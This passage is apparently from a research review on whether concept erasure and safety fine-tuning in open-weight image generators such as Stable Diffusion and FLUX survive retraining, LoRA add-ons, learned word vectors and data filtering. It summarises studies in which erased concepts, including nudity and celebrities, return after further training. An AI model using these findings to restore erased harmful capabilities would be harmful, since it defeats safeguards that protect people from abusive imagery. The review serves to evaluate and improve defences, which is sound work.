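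CeFlune's training may explain why latents that contain the concept can still make the model produce it. The training pairs the concept's name with noised photographs of unrelated things, so the model is never trained on latents that contain the concept. VisualErase does train on such latents, but neither paper tests the other's method, and the two use different tests for latents, so their scores aren't comparable. Li and colleagues also found that brief further training brought Van Gogh's style back in every test picture.

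## What further training does to a safety-tuned model

Someone who can give a downloaded model a learned word or a starting latent can usually retrain it as well. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining from their tests of learned words, but many users retrain models for ordinary purposes. An illustrator might train one on her own drawings so that new pictures match her style. An assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to cover what happens when users change its weights.

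Someone who wants an erased concept back can train the model on pictures of it, and the developer can't prevent this on a downloaded copy. Further training can also bring the concept back by accident.

### Retraining with a small add-on

Full retraining adjusts every weight in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers first described for language models in 2021, keeps those weights frozen and trains a small correction to some of the matrices:

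W_new = W + BA

One of the U-Net's matrices for turning embeddings into keys has 1,280 rows and 768 columns, or 983,040 numbers. If B has 1,280 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 768 columns, together they hold 8,192 numbers, 120 times fewer. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W but can change it in only four independent directions, which is often enough for a style or a character. The add-on is a small file that people can load, combine with others or remove, and that hosting sites can moderate.

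A learned word affects the output only when the prompt contains it. A LoRA add-on changes the model's calculation, so while it is loaded it can affect the output for every prompt, even an empty one.

In the small UCE example, the edit changed the matrix row from (3, 1) to (2, 1), which lowered the output for "airplane" from 3 to 2. A learned word restores the output of 3 with a new embedding, whereas retraining keeps the embedding of "airplane" and changes the row. If retraining returned the row to (3, 1), anyone who typed "airplane" would get an output of 3 again.

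### Concepts that return by accident

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then trained the edited models on other things. They use the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept after such training.

Besides ESD and UCE, they tested SDD, MACE, SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff. SDD resembles ESD, MACE combines an equation like UCE's with further training, and SalUn and SHS first pick out the weights that matter most for the concept. In one test they erased automobiles, ships and birds together, then trained the model on a few dozen pictures of things such as trout, roses, lobsters and oak trees. In another they erased 100 celebrities, then trained the model on 250 pictures of ten others. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased objects or people.

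| Method | Objects: before retraining | Objects: after | Celebrities: before retraining | Celebrities: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2 | 99.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| SHS | 39.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 89.3 |
| SDD | 0.0 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 96.5 |
| SalUn | 83.1 | 91.3 | 36.3 | 93.9 |
| MACE | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training almost completely reversed the erasure of objects by ESD, EraseDiff and SHS. SalUn had hardly erased them in the first place. With MACE, the objects stayed erased but many of the celebrities came back, so a developer who tested it only on objects would have overestimated its reliability. UCE's erasure held in both tests, even though it was tested more severely. LoRA had brought nothing back after UCE, so Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, while they tested the other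 methods only with LoRA.

These results are better evidence that a concept survived erasure than most results from learned words or starting pictures. In most of those experiments, the user supplied examples of the concept, which might have taught the model what it then drew. Pictures of trout and oak trees can't teach a model to draw a car, so if a model draws cars after training on such pictures, even though EraseDiff had been used to erase cars, it must have kept nearly everything it needed to draw them.

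UCE's stability matters less where the edit had little effect to begin with. In a test with prompts for violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, a classifier flagged 64.9% of its pictures before retraining and 67.0% afterwards. For ESD, the share rose from 54.7% to 84.0%. Resurgence was weaker for the film character Iron Man, who reappeared in 37% of pictures with EraseDiff and at most 27% with the other methods, but each of those scores appears to be based on only about 30 pictures.

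Erased objects also occasionally appeared when the prompt asked for something else. A retrained model might draw an automobile when asked for an airplane, for example. This happened in less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, and never for SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. A short test could easily miss it, but it would happen often in a service that generates millions of pictures.

When an erased concept returns by accident, it is also harder to say who is responsible. The illustrator may not know that the developer erased anything, and so may have no reason to test for it before passing on her retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the developer must erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to the person who unintentionally brings it back. If the developer published a list of erased concepts with a test for each, the illustrator could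 at least check whether any had returned.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Suppose the illustrator trains the edited UCE model on pictures of gliders. The edit had also lowered the output for "glider", whose embedding is (0.8, 0.2), from 2.6 to 1.8. If 2.6 is the right value for drawing gliders, training will raise the output back to 2.6. Each adjustment changes the row in proportion to that embedding, so the row moves from (2, 1) to about (2.94, 1.24). This also raises the output for "airplane" to 2.94, almost its old value, although the training pictures included no airplanes.

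Training on dogs would not do this. The embedding of "dog" is (0, 1), so training on it can change only the second number in the row, which is multiplied by 0 for "airplane".

Suriyakumar and colleagues work out the same idea for a very simple diffusion model, in which the network is a single matrix that multiplies the noisy latent to predict the noise. They assume that erasure worked perfectly, so the matrix produces nothing along the directions that represent the concept. They then calculate how strongly new training pushes the matrix along those directions:

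push ≥ 2 · √(1 − ā_t) · √γ

Here γ measures the overlap between the new training and the erased concept. If each is a single direction, √γ is the cosine of the angle between them. Even if they are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1, the push at ā_t = 0.64 is at least 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12. Since it isn't zero, training changes the weights that the edit had cleared.

A second formula estimates how far the weights then move by dividing the push by ā_t · λ + (1 − ā_t), where λ is the largest variance of the new training pictures along the erased directions. At the same noise level, the divisor is 1 if λ is 1 but only 0.424 if λ is 0.1, so the same push moves the weights more than twice as far when the new pictures hardly vary along those directions. This would help explain why a small overlap can have a large effect.

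Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but their formula proves this only in special cases. When the new training has several directions, γ is the smallest overlap among them, so a single perpendicular direction makes it zero. The formula then doesn't guarantee any resurgence, even if the other directions overlap completely. And even if the weights change along the erased directions, the model may not produce a recognisable car. They acknowledge that the analysis may not extend to real, nonlinear networks, and it doesn't predict which erasure methods will withstand further training.

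They suspect that UCE holds because it ties the erased name directly to a more general concept, such as "a celebrity", in the cross-attention layers. UCE may also hold because it barely affects other pictures. Training changes weights only where predictions are wrong, and a UCE model still draws trout and oak trees well, so there is little to correct. ESD damages many unrelated pictures, and training that repairs the damage could restore the erased concept along with them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a good start would be to compare how much each method damages other concepts with how much of the erased concept returns after retraining.

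### Near neighbours and the concept itself

If overlap is the cause, it should matter how similar the new pictures are to the erased concept. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) trained erased models on ten concepts in turn, with 50 pictures of each. When the erased concept was golf balls, the ten ranged from golf clubs and driving ranges to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They made the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that contained a golf ball, which makes it less likely that the pictures retaught the concept by accident.

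A classifier recognised golf balls in 98% of the original model's pictures. With ESD-u erasure, the figure was 0% before retraining and 54% after retraining on all ten concepts. It rose from 0% to 46% with SalUn, from 0% to 15% with MACE, from 1% to 11% with UCE, and from 0% to 4% with Receler. Each score comes from 100 pictures, so small differences mean little, but the gap between ESD-u and UCE agrees with Suriyakumar's results.

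George and colleagues claim that erased concepts return even after training on general or unrelated things, but their results leave some doubt about this. For ESD-u, golf balls were back in 34% of pictures after training on four concepts. Those four could have been mostly golf equipment, because one passage in the supplement says the least similar concepts came first and another says they came last. Related training is also harder to interpret for styles, because the styles used to bring back Van Gogh included Expressionism and Neo-Impressionism, which might themselves have taught the model something close to his.

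Methods that held up for one concept failed for another. After the same kind of retraining, the rate for nudity rose from 0% to 61% with Receler and from 16% to 70% with MACE. Receler's rate for golf balls rose only from 0% to 4%. The nudity test used only 20 prompts, but developers have the strongest reason to want a lasting result for that concept. UCE's rate for Brad Pitt rose from 4% to 24%, so its near-perfect results with celebrities in the first study were not fully repeated.

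In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained models to produce the erased object again, using example pictures of it in one test and noise predictions for it in the other. The next table shows their averages for ten objects beside the earlier results for ESD and UCE. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of pictures showing the concept when the user simply types its name, and the second is the percentage after the change.

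| Study | What the user changes | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Weights, with pictures of other celebrities | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Weights, with pictures of other objects | 19.2 → 99.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 |
| George and colleagues | Weights, with ten concepts other than golf balls | 0 → 54 | 1 → 11 |
| Liu and Zhang | Weights, with pictures of the object | 0.5 → 47.0 | 11.2 → 58.3 |
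| Liu and Zhang | Weights, with noise predictions for the object | 0.5 → 76.7 | 11.2 → 48.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Only a learned word | 3.6 → 65.9 | 4.4 → 71.2 |

The studies used different versions of ESD and different classifiers, so UCE and ESD are easier to compare within a row than across rows. When a model is trained further on something other than the erased concept, the concept stays erased far better with UCE than with ESD. UCE does slightly worse than ESD against a learned word, and training on the erased object itself brings it back after either method. UCE looks like the safer choice against accidental changes by honest users, but it offers little more protection than ESD against someone who wants the concept back.

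Liu and Zhang take their results to show that erasure leaves the model's knowledge of the concept largely intact. Their tests are weaker evidence for this than training on trout, because example pictures teach the model the object again. The noise predictions may also reteach it, since the formula appears to take them from the original, unerased model. Results also varied between objects. After UCE, training with example pictures raised the result for chain saws from 0% to 98.5% but lowered it for golf balls from 68.5% to 15%.

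### Trying to make harmful retraining fail

If retraining undoes erasure, a developer might try to make the model bad at learning the unwanted concept, which researchers call immunisation. An early method, IMMA, simulates the harmful retraining in advance and looks for weights that make that training work poorly. It needs a separate run for each way of retraining, and it also makes the model worse at learning harmless things.

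Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, try to reduce this damage by alternating between two tasks. In the first, the program trains the whole U-Net in the usual way on pictures of safe concepts. In the second, it takes pictures of the unwanted concept and changes only the cross-attention layers, to minimise

L_immunise = −E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ] + β · Σ ‖h_j − n_j‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign, as in gradient ascent. The second term, weighted by β, sums the mean squared differences between h_j and n_j. Here h_j denotes the activations in layer j, which are the intermediate numbers that the layer passes to the next, and n_j denotes random numbers with the same average and spread.

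Abdalla and colleagues add the second term because a model can produce bad pictures of a concept while its inner layers still represent the concept well, so later training would only have to reconnect those layers to the output. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that end in a classifier. Many erasure methods appear to work mainly because the last layer's features no longer line up with that classifier. The second term pushes the activations towards random numbers, which is meant to remove the information itself and leave less to reconnect.

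The GIFT paper tested its immunisation method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and sexual content, using different pictures for the immunisation and the attacks. Most of the retraining used DreamBooth, which changes a model's weights to teach it a particular subject from a few pictures. When ESD had been used to erase Van Gogh's style, the model could produce it again within 100 training steps. GIFT blocked the style for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy the training pictures but did not follow the rest of the prompt, so a request for a cat in Van Gogh's style produced something like one of the paintings, without the cat.

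For objects, GIFT resisted retraining somewhat less than IMMA did but left the model much better at learning other subjects. A model immunised against one tortoise toy could still learn a particular bass guitar. With sexual content, further ordinary training on a barn and mountains improved harmless pictures and made the model more resistant to retraining. Abdalla and colleagues don't explain this result. It is the opposite of concept resurgence, where harmless training weakened the safeguard, so the experiment would be worth repeating with other concepts.

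Delaying the style's return by several hundred steps makes retraining take longer, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to keep training or try other settings. The only evidence for LoRA is one figure of example pictures. The paper lists textual inversion among the ways of adapting a model but doesn't test it. It also doesn't test training on unrelated pictures, which undid ESD and EraseDiff. Each model was immunised against only one concept, and the developer needs representative pictures of it. Abdalla and colleagues say that GIFT doesn't guarantee immunity and that future techniques might get around it.

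Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) present a newer erasure method, TRuST, in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. TRuST searches for the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture matches the unwanted concept. It repeats the search after every training step because the set of important weights keeps changing. They used it to erase nudity, then retrained the model for 30 steps on 349 pictures of the erased concept. The share of flagged pictures on I2P rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%.

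Mansi and colleagues describe the recovery as negligible under this limited test, which is fair. Thirty steps can be enough to restore an erased concept, since Suriyakumar and colleagues saw celebrities return after only 20 steps with MACE. But Suriyakumar and colleagues ran their main tests for 1,000 steps, and Mansi and colleagues didn't test any other erasure method with the same 30 steps. Without that comparison, the low figure could mean either that the model is robust or that the retraining was too weak.

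People often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it fits on a smaller graphics card, which alters every weight slightly. Mansi and colleagues also tested this change and found that going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers barely affected TRuST's resistance to users' prompts or to automated prompt search. They didn't test the coarser 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which change the weights more.

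## What developers of open-weight models do before release, and how well it works

Further training can undo an edit to the weights, so developers usually combine safety fine-tuning with other safeguards. These safeguards differ most in how much of each remains after someone downloads the model and runs it alone.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | What is left on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
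| Data filtering | Removes pictures before training | The gap in the model's knowledge, until someone trains it on such pictures |
| Safety fine-tuning | Changes the finished weights | The changed weights, until an unusual input or further training gets around them |
| Licence | Forbids some uses and may require filters | A legal duty, which the developer can rarely check |
| Filters at generation | Supplies software that checks prompts and pictures | Nothing, if the user turns the software off |
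| Moderation by hosting sites | Asks sites to remove harmful models and add-ons | Nothing for files that people already have |

### Removing pictures before training

If the developer removes pictures of a concept from the training data, the model may never learn it, in which case users can recover little of it through textual inversion or by trying different seeds. This makes data filtering the main alternative to erasing a concept after training. However, the developer has to choose which concepts to remove before an expensive training run.

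Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Each picture in LAION-5B came with a score for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and the company left out pictures with high scores. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so the company relaxed it for version 2.1 a month later. Schramowski's tests showed that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce sexual pictures.

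Filters miss some pictures, and a model can also combine things it has learned separately. For example, it might learn what medicine bottles and a company's logo look like from lawful pictures, then combine them into a counterfeit label. A model could likewise produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without having been trained on any. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

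In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this advice with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed pictures of children from the training data, kept pictures with glasses, and checked whether the model could still combine the two.

One comparison tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures that showed children, which would still miss millions in a dataset of billions. It also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed no child. Since most pictures in the test set showed no child, these mistakes made up about two-thirds of everything it flagged.

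Creţu and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion's U-Net from scratch on two public datasets, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results. If a share r of attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The researchers looked for the smallest number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. For the filtered models, it was 12 with one dataset and 9 with the other. Needing 12 attempts means that about 23% of single attempts succeeded. Filtering had an effect, since raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, but 12 attempts take very little time.

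The model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts, and Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering will protect even less at the scale of commercial models. But their two datasets differed in more than size. They estimate that filtering missed about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger, or roughly 0.6% and 2% of the pictures that remained. The larger dataset also consisted entirely of pictures with faces, which probably made its model better at drawing people.

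The filter also had side effects. The model trained on the filtered dataset of faces had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because the filter had removed most pictures of playgrounds along with the children. A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems but caused others. A far more drastic filter can work better against prompts. OpenAI trained a model called GLIDE on data without people, and its researchers could not get it to draw people, but few customers would want such a model.

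### When the filter misses nothing

To find out what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a green, cat-like Pokémon that was certainly missing from the training data because it first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. Neither its name nor 20 descriptions produced a recognisable Sprigatito. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. When they scrambled the name so that the model could no longer use the Spanish word for a small cat inside it, the model succeeded in 85 of 100.

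A perfect filter may therefore stop people who only write prompts, but not people who retrain the model. In the test with the glasses, further training also removed most of the protection. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. "None" is right for people willing to retrain the model but too strong for those who download it and only write prompts, who face the same obstacle as users of a hosted model without other safeguards.

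Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in, so a model may not be equally able to produce both. They also removed only one half of the combination. Black Forest Labs filters out nude and pornographic pictures instead, and this study doesn't show how well that works.

### How much unsafe data matters

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, directly varied the amount of unsafe material in the training data. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter transformer on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the share a classifier had labelled unsafe. The label covered nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. Each trained model then generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to bring out unsafe content.

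| Training data | Pictures flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the original data) | 20.6% |
| None, according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| None, according to any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| None, with real pictures from the web instead of generated ones | 23.1% |
| None, with a text encoder trained for safety | 9.6% |
| None, followed by further training on safe pictures | 25.3% |

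Models trained on less unsafe data produced fewer unsafe pictures, with no measurable loss of quality. The effect depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data. When the same 96,000 unsafe pictures were mixed into eight million pictures, 20.6% of results were flagged, compared with 26.2% when they were mixed into one million. This suggests that a higher proportion of missed unsafe pictures could explain why the larger dataset gave Creţu and colleagues weaker protection.

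However, filtering helped only modestly. Friedrich and colleagues say it removed about 35% of the risk from hostile prompts, but their baseline was a dataset to which they had added duplicates of unsafe pictures. Compared with the original data, filtering cut the share of pictures flagged for these prompts by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of pictures were flagged for every model, so users who weren't looking for unsafe pictures would have noticed no difference.

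Unsafe pictures that the first classifier missed can't easily explain the 16.6% that remained, because most of the other classifiers agreed with it that 99% of the supposedly clean pictures were safe. Friedrich and colleagues think the model composes unsafe scenes from safe parts. This fits the differences between categories, since nudity and sexual content depended strongly on the training data, while hate and self-harm did not. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can put together a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects.

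The last row of the table resembles concept resurgence but probably has a different cause, because this model was trained on hardly any unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training on attractive pictures makes the model more capable and its results more realistic, so the classifiers flag more of them. Whatever the cause, a developer who measures safety after filtering and then trains the model further on attractive pictures has to measure safety again.

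### Keeping the useful part of unwanted pictures

Filtering works much better for objects with a distinctive appearance. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) divided ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, into 131 permitted classes related to dogs and 869 restricted classes, such as garbage trucks. They trained a U-Net on all the classes and requested pictures of restricted objects. A classifier recognised the requested object in 67% of the pictures, compared with 2% when the U-Net was trained only on the permitted classes. For a transformer, the figure fell from 56% to 0%.

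Most erasure studies lack a control model trained without the concept, and this test comes close to providing one. But it was an easy test for filtering, because the labels made the filter almost exact and a model trained on little besides dogs has learned few features that it could combine into a truck.

The filtered models' images also became somewhat less varied. The U-Net scored 0.57 for the permitted classes on a measure of how much of the range of real photographs a model covers, compared with 0.68 when trained on the full dataset. Removing photographs of trucks, for example, also removes examples of shadows, camera angles and wet roads that would have helped the model generate pictures of dogs.

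Sundara Rajan and colleagues therefore keep the restricted pictures but send what the model learns from them to separate places. A language model splits a caption such as "a dark garbage truck on sand" into "a garbage truck" and "a dark object on sand". A restricted branch of each attention layer receives the object, and a shared branch receives the rest. During training, the layer adds both results to the picture's current values x:

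x_new = x + Δx_shared + Δx_restricted

For permitted pictures, a third branch replaces the restricted one. After training, the developer deletes the restricted branch. If that branch contributed 0.5 to a number and the shared branch contributed 0.2, only the 0.2 remains.

With that branch removed, neither model drew any restricted object that the classifier could recognise. The U-Net's variety score recovered to 0.70, and the transformer drew the permitted classes correctly in 91% of pictures, up from 79% with filtered data. When the restricted branch was switched back on, the U-Net drew restricted objects in 42% of pictures and the transformer in 62%.

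For an open-weight release, the developer could publish the model without the restricted branch, so users would have nothing to switch back on. The method still requires a list of concepts before training begins. The Sprigatito example shows that further training can teach a model something it has never seen, so deleting the branch is unlikely to stop users from adding a concept that way.

### Safety fine-tuning at Black Forest Labs

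Black Forest Labs has published safety reports for its FLUX models, which generate pictures from text and edit users' pictures. NVIDIA carries the report for FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing model described earlier, on its page for the model. Black Forest Labs filtered sexual and other unsuitable pictures out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model several times to stop it from producing CSAM or intimate pictures of people who had not consented. Outside testers tried text prompts and uploaded pictures on 21 intermediate versions of the hosted and open-weight models before a final test of the versions the company planned to release.

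The report says only that both models showed very high resilience, and that the open-weight one did better than similar models. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) gives figures for the next generation, FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Cinder, an outside company, tested them before, during and after fine-tuning, with about 3,800 prompts covering text and picture inputs. People judged whether each result broke the rules.

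Fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The released models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The lightest models, which Black Forest Labs expects most people to run at home, had the fewest.

These results are better than most erasure studies would suggest, and the tests cover uploaded pictures, which many academic tests leave out. But the company published the results itself and gives only relative rates. A tenth of a 60% violation rate is 6%, or 228 violations in 3,800 tests, while a tenth of a 5% rate is 0.5%, or 19 violations. The reductions for fine-tuning also vary widely, from 77%, which leaves 23 of every 100 violations, to 98%, which leaves two.

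The comparison with other developers may also favour FLUX.2, because Black Forest Labs used Cinder's results to improve its models during development and then had Cinder run the same evaluation on competitors' models. Some of those models accept only one kind of input, so Cinder couldn't test all the models in the same way. FLUX.2's advantage is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but a test that no developer had seen beforehand would measure it better.

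Black Forest Labs doesn't mention learned word vectors, and says the evaluation could not measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA add-ons. It expects its safeguards to make harmful retraining harder than with other models, but gives no test results for this. Evidence from other models is mixed, since some kinds of erasure survive further training far better than others. The figures are useful for judging how a downloaded copy of FLUX.2 responds to prompts and pictures, but are of very little use once someone retrains it.

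### Licences, filters and hosting sites

A licence is a contract with whoever downloads the model. Black Forest Labs released its larger FLUX.2 models under a non-commercial licence, and says the licences for its most capable open models prohibit unlawful use and require filters. Deployers of FLUX.1 Kontext must use either filters or manual review. The company may check at random on the deployers it knows about, but it can't check this way on a person who runs the model at home.

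The two smallest FLUX.2 models come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't limit how people use the software. They are also among the easiest to run on an ordinary computer. For these models, the company depends almost entirely on its changes to the data and the weights, so their good results in Cinder's test matter more.

Black Forest Labs filters prompts, uploaded pictures and results on its own service. Customers can adjust the filters for some kinds of content, such as gore, but can't adjust or remove those for CSAM and non-consensual intimate pictures. The company also supplies filters with its open-weight models. It says later tests with Cinder suggest that standard moderation can remove nearly all the remaining violations, though only where somebody runs it.

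Filters make mistakes too, especially with content they weren't designed for. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* reports that the filter that came with Stable Diffusion flagged 27% to 46% of pictures containing offensive words across four image models. A program that read the words in the pictures and passed them to an offensive-language detector flagged 50% to 91%. The detector had recognised every offensive word in the prompts, but image models often misspell words, and a small error can hide a word from the software while people still understand it. Some words are also offensive only beside a particular picture.

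Even on a hosted service, filters help only if the operator uses them. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women and girls without their consent, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, xAI controlled the model and could have filtered both the prompts and the images.

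The last safeguard is moderation by the sites that host models. Black Forest Labs watches for misuse of its models, asks websites and services to take down what it finds, and says that Hugging Face and CivitAI, another site where people share models and add-ons, are improving their moderation. Removing a harmful add-on makes it harder to find, which particularly hinders people who couldn't train one themselves. But removal doesn't affect private copies, and the company acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw a model after release.

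### The models researchers test and the models people download

Most of the evidence on erasure comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used model in such studies. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 860 million parameters, while the largest FLUX.2 model is a transformer with 32 billion, about 37 times as many.

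Whether erasure works depends on a model's design as much as its size. UCE and ESD-x both change the cross-attention layers. According to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers, and they process prompts with a second text encoder, T5, as well as CLIP. Most erasure methods therefore need changes before they work on these models. The paper's own method, HiRM, edits only the CLIP encoder, which a developer can put into FLUX without further training. As with AdvUnlearn, a user could put the old encoder back.

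Adapted versions of the older methods can fail badly. In tests on FLUX.1, *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) found that a classifier still recognised the erased objects in over 75% of cases with every existing method, including ESD, UCE, MACE and STEREO. Its own method, AVCE, reduced this to 16%. For explicit content, three kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against each of the older methods and 13% to 17% of the time against AVCE.

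Some of that gap may come from how well the researchers adapted the competing methods, since they had less reason to perfect those than their own. Still, STEREO was among the most robust methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the results suggest that a good score on that model may not carry over to others.

In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) similarly found in tests on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 that the few existing adaptations either failed to erase harmful content reliably or damaged too much else. Their method, also called GEM, trains the model towards a safe alternative and away from the unwanted concept at the same time, concentrating on the most influential stages of generation. It lowered the rate of unsafe pictures by 17 percentage points for nudity and 15 for gore compared with EraseFlow, the best earlier method for these models. In a test of erasing celebrities, it raised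 the share of other celebrities that the model could still draw from 17% to 75%.

Developers also often release a faster, distilled copy of a model, trained to imitate the original in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that unwanted concepts can pass from the original to the copy and become stronger there. They also found that a common kind of safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to prefer a safe picture over an unsafe one, worked poorly on distilled models, because it relies on errors in the predicted noise that no longer match how these models generate pictures. Their method instead compares the finished pictures that the model predicts from neighbouring noise levels, and can erase a concept from the distilled copy in about 15 minutes on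 one graphics card.

A safety test therefore has to use the exact version that people will download. Black Forest Labs did have its models tested after distillation.

Newer models may also be less safe to begin with. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. This could happen without developers becoming careless, because more capable models follow all prompts more closely, including harmful ones. Some developers also aim to prevent only illegal pictures, while the study's classifier flags much more.

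### What the law requires

As of October 2026, most of the relevant laws apply to people who make or share particular pictures, or to services that host them.

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act adds a ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, due to apply from 2 December 2026. The Act's prohibitions cover both putting an AI system on the market and using it, so they can bind developers and deployers, and its exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to banned practices. The Act doesn't count someone who uses a system privately as a deployer, so private use remains a matter for national criminal law. Because the Act distinguishes between an AI system and the model inside it, the ban's effect on a company that publishes only weights is less clear than its effect on the maker of an app.

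In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This offence came into force in early 2026. Older law already covers realistic computer-made pictures of child abuse. These offences apply to the user, while the Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content.

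In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of real people without their consent, even if the pictures are AI-made. Platforms must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to platforms and the people who publish the pictures, but not to the model's developer. Federal law also prohibits obscene pictures of child sexual abuse, even when no real child was involved.

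The law also limits what researchers can test. Creţu's and Friedrich's teams both say they could not legally work with CSAM, so their evidence on the most serious harm is indirect. It comes from images of children wearing glasses and from classifiers for broader kinds of unsafe content.
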